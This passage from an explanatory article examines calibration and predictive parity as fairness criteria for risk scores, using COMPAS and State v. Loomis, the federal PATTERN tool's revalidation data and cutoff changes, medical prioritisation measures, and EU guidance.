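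*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* raises a different objection, arguing that people don't normally consider an employer unfairly biased just because its hiring judgments are uncalibrated, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be held to another standard. On this view, fairness doesn't require calibration, and it may be acceptable to adjust an algorithm's results to reduce a gap in false positive rates. If an interviewer's "strong" ratings were right for 70% of the men and 60% of the women who received them, many people would hesitate to call the interviewer unfair.

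But not everyone shares the intuition about hiring. Psychologists in the 1960s defined bias in employment tests in almost exactly these terms. One could also reverse the comparison and criticize employers for failures of calibration. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* raises this possibility in its subtitle, a question about whether our view of algorithms should change our view of everything else.

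### The many groups a person belongs to

Hu attacks the argument about evidence itself, which both Long and Hedden rely on. They hold that if a score is calibrated by race, a score of 8 means the same thing for a black and a white defendant. Real people, however, also have an age, a sex and many other characteristics. In Hu's example, everyone has a score of 8, the eight groups are equally large, and the outcome occurs at these rates:

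| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The average is 80% for black people, white people, 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. It isn't calibrated by sex, since the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a white woman aged 20. Her chance is 80% based on her race alone or her age alone, 67.5% based on her sex alone, and 70% based on all three. An official can't tell from calibration by race which of these figures to use.

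Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A person belongs to many classes with different rates, and there is no agreed rule for choosing the right one. Requiring calibration for every class would not solve the problem, because only a perfect predictor could achieve it. Hu accepts that multicalibration makes predictions more accurate, but denies that it solves the problem. If officials did know the right class for each person, they could look up its rate directly and would not need the assurance that calibration is supposed to give.

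Even the narrower claim that calibration by race removes an official's reason to consider race holds only if the official knows nothing about the person except the score. In the table, black men have an average rate of 90% and white men 95%, while black women have 70% and white women 65%. An official who knows only the score learns nothing more from a person's race, but one who also knows the person's sex would learn something from it. Judges nearly always know more about a defendant than a score, so calibration by race gives them a weaker assurance than the phrase "means the same thing" suggests.

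Hu's argument defeats the claim that calibration by race guarantees that a score means the same thing for everyone, but it doesn't show that miscalibration is harmless. In Long's example, the court still detains black defendants at a lower risk on average. Hu accepts that calibration can serve as a diagnostic that helps people look for other kinds of unfairness. A diagnostic need not be pass or fail. In 2026, Elzayn and Goldin still regard calibration within groups as an important part of fairness, and they consider it an advantage that their measure shows how far a score departs from calibration.

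## How courts, agencies and hospitals have used the criterion, 2016 to 2026

Officials have mostly used calibration as a diagnostic, which is the use Hu accepts. The US Department of Justice checks every year whether its prison risk score predicts equally well across groups and publishes the results, but it keeps using the score even though the score fails the check. Courts and regulators have tended to ask for accuracy or an absence of bias without saying how to measure either.

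### State v. Loomis

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled on COMPAS in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* on 13 July 2016, five days after Northpointe published its reply to ProPublica. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote the opinion. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The sentencing judge cited the COMPAS assessment when ruling out probation, and imposed consecutive sentences that included six years in prison.

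Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process because its formula was secret, because it described groups instead of him, and because it took gender into account. The court disagreed, holding that a judge may consider a COMPAS score along with other factors if the score does not determine the outcome. The court upheld the sentence because Loomis's judge had given independent reasons for it.

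The court also required any presentence report containing a COMPAS score to warn the judge that:

- Northpointe treats the tool as proprietary and does not disclose how it weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Some studies have asked whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
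- Agencies must keep monitoring and re-norming risk tools as populations change.

The warning about minority offenders is hard for a judge to apply because it could mean three things. It could mean that a larger share of minority offenders get high scores, which will happen with any well-calibrated score if their arrest rate is higher. It could refer to ProPublica's false positive rates, which Bradley reported while noting that Northpointe disputed the analysis. Or it could mean that high scores exaggerate the risk of minority offenders. Predictive parity and calibration address this last meaning, the only one that would give a judge a reason to discount a particular defendant's score.

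The court came closer to addressing the criterion when it discussed gender. Wisconsin argued that men and women reoffend at different rates, so a tool that ignored gender would be inaccurate for both. The court agreed that such a tool would apparently "misclassify both genders", which is essentially the argument for calibration within groups.

However, the two sides could not agree on how COMPAS uses gender, because the formula is secret. According to the state, the software assesses everyone in the same way and then compares each person with a norm group of the same gender. That alone would not make a score mean the same thing for men and women. Ranking people within their own sex equalizes the share who get the high-risk label, for example the top 30% of each sex. If women have a lower base rate, they must then have a lower PPV, a higher NPV or both.

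COMPAS remained in use after the ruling. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections had chosen it as its statewide tool in 2012, and equivant, which still sells the software, tells customers in *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* that the state can continue to use it to aid sentencing. The department expects its staff to disagree with an actuarial score in about 10% of cases, so the final risk ratings might not be calibrated even if the scores were perfectly calibrated.

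### The federal prison score

Federal prisons use a different tool, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), which the Department of Justice developed under the First Step Act of 2018. It adds up points for factors such as age, criminal history, misconduct in prison and completed programmes. Men and women have separate versions, each with one score for general recidivism and another for violent recidivism. The totals place people in a minimum, low, medium or high risk category, and if a person's two scores fall in different categories, the higher one applies.

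Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days they take part in approved programmes. Those who stay in the minimum or low risk category earn 15 days, or about 60 extra days of credit a year. With few exceptions, only people in these two categories can use their credits to leave prison early.

The Act requires an annual review of the tool to look for "disparities among similarly classified prisoners of different demographic groups", as quoted by the website Prison Professors. This wording comes close to writing predictive parity, which also compares people with the same classification, into law, but it does not specify which outcomes the reviewers should compare.

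The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) followed 40,293 people for three years after their release in the 12 months to September 2019. General recidivism meant a new arrest or a return to federal prison. The reviewers used the regression test that psychologists had developed for exams. They predicted recidivism from race alone, from the score alone, from both together, and finally with an interaction to see whether the racial gap changed with the score. The model with both race and score gives the average gap between each group and white people of the same sex with the same score, in percentage points:

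| | General, men | General, women | Violent, men | Violent, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6 | −7.9 | +4.9 | +1.6 |
| Hispanic | −4.3 | −4.4 | +1.3 | +0.9* |
| Native American | +12.5 | +11.1 | +1.4* | +2.2* |
| Asian | −9.3 | −9.9* | −2.1* | −3.3* |

\* Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

A negative number means that the group reoffended less than white people with the same score, so the tool overpredicts the group's risk. For black men, the gap on the general scale equals roughly six points, judging by how steeply recidivism rises with the score in the same data. A black man with 45 points therefore has about the same risk as a white man with 39. The medium category starts at 40, so only the white man can earn credits at the faster rate.

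The overprediction has grown. Among people released in 2016 and 2017, it was 2 to 3 points for black men and 6 to 7 for black women. The National Institute of Justice suggests changes in arrest rates may have contributed, but says they do not fully explain the gap for black women.

### What the predictive values add

The same review reports predictive values and error rates, treating the medium and high categories as a positive prediction. For men on the general scale they were:

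| | PPV | NPV | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 72% | 74% | 19% | 37% |
| Black | 66% | 72% | 41% | 23% |
| Hispanic | 66% | 73% | 23% | 39% |
| Native American | 83% | 47% | 41% | 25% |
| Asian | 67% | 86% | 12% | 37% |

In Broward County, the higher-risk label was correct slightly more often for black defendants than for white ones, so Northpointe could defend COMPAS by pointing to its predictive values. PATTERN can't be defended this way, because black men have both a lower PPV than white men and more than twice the false positive rate. The PPV gap of 6 points is about seven times its standard error, so chance can't explain it. Still, the ratio of the two PPVs is 92%, which would easily satisfy the 80% rule.

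The NPVs, by contrast, do not reveal the problem. Black men in the lower categories reoffended slightly more often than white men in them because a smaller share of the black men were far below the cutoff. About a third of the white men in these categories were in the minimum category, compared with a tenth of the black men. Taken alone, the difference in reoffending would suggest that the tool underestimated black men's risk. An auditor who looked only at the lower-risk label would miss an overprediction that, in the regression, is about the same size all along the scale.

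For Native American men, the tool instead underestimates reoffending. More than half of those in the lower categories reoffended. Correcting this would raise Native American men's scores, and fewer would qualify for early release, when 65% are already in the medium or high category. Equal calibration would therefore help black prisoners on the general scale but make early release harder for Native American prisoners to get.

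PATTERN does better by sex, because men and women have their own point systems and cutoffs:

| General recidivism within three years | Minimum | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10% | 31% | 59% | 78% |
| Women | 7% | 34% | 56% | 70% |

PATTERN's risk categories mean roughly the same thing for men and women, except for the high category. As a result, the error rates differ greatly between the sexes. The false positive rate is 29% for men and 11% for women, and the false negative rate is 30% for men and 64% for women. Downey had calculated that COMPAS would involve a similar trade-off. The gap in PPV between men and women is 7 percentage points for PATTERN and 12 for COMPAS.

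The National Institute of Justice calls unequal prediction its leading concern about PATTERN. It distinguishes this from "differential impact", its term for groups having different shares of people in each risk category, which could persist even if the data and predictions were unbiased. It acknowledges that no tool can satisfy every definition of fairness when base rates differ between groups. It prioritizes equal prediction partly because researchers in the field do, citing Skeem and Lowenkamp's work on probationers.

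### What the Justice Department changed

The department removed age at first arrest from the tool before adopting it, because of concerns about its effect on racial disparities. It later found coding and scoring errors in the tool and replaced it with a corrected version, 1.3. Connecticut Public (2022) reported the department's assessment that the new version would "neither exacerbate nor solve these racial bias issues".

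In April 2022, the Attorney General also changed the cutoffs on the general scales so that more people would count as minimum or low risk. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022) estimated the effect on men, using data on people released in 2016 and 2017:

| Men in the minimum or low category | Old cutoffs | New cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| White | 55.7% | 65.2% |
| Black | 31.7% | 43.1% |
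| Hispanic | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| Native American | 21.7% | 33.8% |
| Asian | 70.0% | 78.9% |

Under the old cutoffs, white men were 1.76 times as likely as black men to be in the lower categories. The ratio fell to 1.51, calculated from the percentages in the department's table. (The department prints 1.42, which does not match those percentages.) The gap between the two groups narrowed only from 24 percentage points to 22.

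The change helped the black men who moved into the lower categories, but it could not fix the unequal prediction, because moving a cutoff changes which scores qualify for a benefit without changing how much risk a score represents. Giving each race its own conversion table would address the problem directly, but the U.S. Department of Justice has limited itself to "legally permissible options". Using race in this way would invite the constitutional challenge that Corbett-Davies and colleagues described for separate thresholds.

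The department did not change the cutoffs on the violent scales because it regards them as a public safety check. The tool underpredicts black men's risk on the violent scale by about 5 points, so calibrating both scales would lower their general scores but raise their violent ones. Because the higher of the two categories counts, some men who benefit from a lower general score would be hurt by a higher violent score.

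In 2023, the Bureau of Prisons began working with the University of California, Berkeley, to measure recidivism by new convictions instead of arrests. The National Institute of Justice hoped this could reduce some of the unequal prediction, but did not know when the data would be ready. The general scale already predicts too many arrests for black prisoners relative to white prisoners. If police also arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the scale overstates black prisoners' offending by even more.

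PATTERN is still in use. GAO's *Federal Prisons* (2026), a January report by Congress's audit agency, describes version 1.3, which the department adopted in 2022. The report found that the Federal Bureau of Prisons does not keep accurate data on participation in the programmes that earn credits. Prisoners can lower their scores by completing programmes, so poor records may also affect the scores. The Bureau's *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives* (2026), a policy issued in May, still lists a recidivism risk assessment among the Act's requirements.

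### Who gets scarce medical care

Doctors use risk scores both to decide on treatment and to rank patients for limited places. Calibration matters most for treatment decisions. For example, whether a patient with an irregular heartbeat should take a blood thinner depends on their risk of stroke. If the score overstates that risk for one group, some of its members will take a drug they don't need. Researchers often check calibration by plotting observed against predicted risk and fitting a line, which should have a slope close to 1 and an intercept close to 0. They can test calibration within groups by doing this separately for each group.

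Kidney specialists can see only so many patients, and a widely used equation helps to decide whom they see first. In *Towards Fair Predictions*, Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) argue that people with similar medical needs should have a similar chance of getting priority, whatever their group. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, and prefer separation (error rate balance) to sufficiency for ranking patients.

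They propose a measure that compares pairs of patients from different groups. If R is the predicted risk and T is the time until a patient falls ill, the measure for groups a and b is

P(Rᵢ > Rⱼ | Tᵢ < Tⱼ, patient i in a, patient j in b).

Among pairs in which a patient from group a fell ill before a patient from group b, this measure is the share in which the score had ranked the patient from a as riskier. Researchers leave out pairs for which they don't know who fell ill first, for instance because one patient dropped out of the study early. Adding the same amount to every score in one group would change this measure but not the AUC within each group. Wang and colleagues report that on heart disease data it detected differences between groups that existing measures missed.

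The measure can also show a large gap when the scores are exactly right. Take two invented groups of 100 patients. In group A, half have an 80% risk of falling ill within a year and half have a 40% risk. In group B, half have a 60% risk and half have a 20% risk. The scores equal the true risks, and patients fall ill in exactly those proportions. If the comparison is between patients who fall ill during the year and patients who don't, the results are:

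| Pair | Sick patient ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Sick patient from A, healthy patient from B | 89% |
| Sick patient from B, healthy patient from A | 56% |

A sick patient from group B is much less likely to get priority over a healthy patient from group A than a sick patient from group A is to get priority over a healthy patient from group B. This gap may be a good reason to offer group B more places or to look for better tests, but it does not show that the score is wrong about anyone's risk. A hospital with no better data could close the gap only by ranking some patients from group B above higher-risk patients from group A.

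Wang and colleagues also object that a perfectly calibrated score can rank patients in completely the wrong order, which is true of equal calibration but not of calibration within groups. A stronger objection is that a calibrated score can be too coarse to rank patients well. Neither kind of measure helps if the hospital predicts the wrong outcome, as with the health-cost score.

### More than two labels and two groups

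A hospital may sort patients into several levels of urgency, and PATTERN has four categories and five racial and ethnic groups. Chouldechova's definition of predictive parity covers only one positive label. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, extend it to any number of labels and groups. Let Ŷ be the predicted class and Y the true one. For every class k and every pair of groups a and b, they require

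P(Y = k | Ŷ = k, A = a) = P(Y = k | Ŷ = k, A = b).

Each label must therefore be correct equally often in every group. With two labels, this means equal PPV and equal NPV, so the extension is stricter than the original definition. With three or more labels, it is weaker than sufficiency, because it ignores which outcome occurs when a label is wrong. Suppose the label "urgent" is correct for 70% of the patients who receive it in each of two groups. The remaining 30% are routine cases in the first group and emergencies in the second. The condition holds for this label, but the mistakes are far more dangerous in the second group.

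Grazioso and colleagues measure departures from the condition by the largest gap for any label between any two groups. They also treat each combination of characteristics, such as race and sex, as its own group. This prevents a good average from hiding one badly served group, but it makes the result sensitive to small samples. On PATTERN's general scales, the largest PPV gap between any two combinations of race and sex is 37 points, from 54% for black women to 91% for Asian women. The 91% comes from only 11 women in the medium and high categories, ten of whom reoffended. An auditor who used the largest gap without a confidence interval could direct most of the effort at a difference that arose by chance.

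Grazioso and colleagues consider sufficiency particularly desirable for applications such as clinical decision support, because the people using a prediction need it to be equally reliable for every group. Wang and colleagues focus on the patients who compete for care and reach the opposite preference. Hospitals that use predicted risk to decide treatment and also rank patients to ration care may need to report both kinds of measure.

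### What official guidance asks for

In March 2026, a task force of the Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organisation, published a framework to help agencies decide whether and how to use AI. In September it added three case studies, one of them on AI tools that classify people in state prisons. In *Critical Case Studies*, Roberts (2026) introduces them as examples of how to reason about a tool, and explains that the right questions depend on factors such as the tool's purpose, the people it affects and the agency's capacity for oversight. The introduction does not endorse predictive parity or any other statistical measure of fairness.

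European law also leaves the choice of fairness measure open. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases and take appropriate measures. Under a 2026 amendment, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act. Grazioso and colleagues point out that neither the Act nor the EU's data protection regulation specifies how to measure bias, so developers, standards bodies and, in the end, those who interpret discrimination law must decide.

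EU discrimination law may give predictive parity a different role from its role in the PATTERN reviews. Under that law, a neutral practice is indirectly discriminatory if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. Someone challenging a risk score could cite a group's higher share of positive labels or higher false positive rate as evidence of disadvantage. The developer could then argue, much as Northpointe did in 2016, that equal predictive values justify the score, and a court would have to decide whether they were enough.
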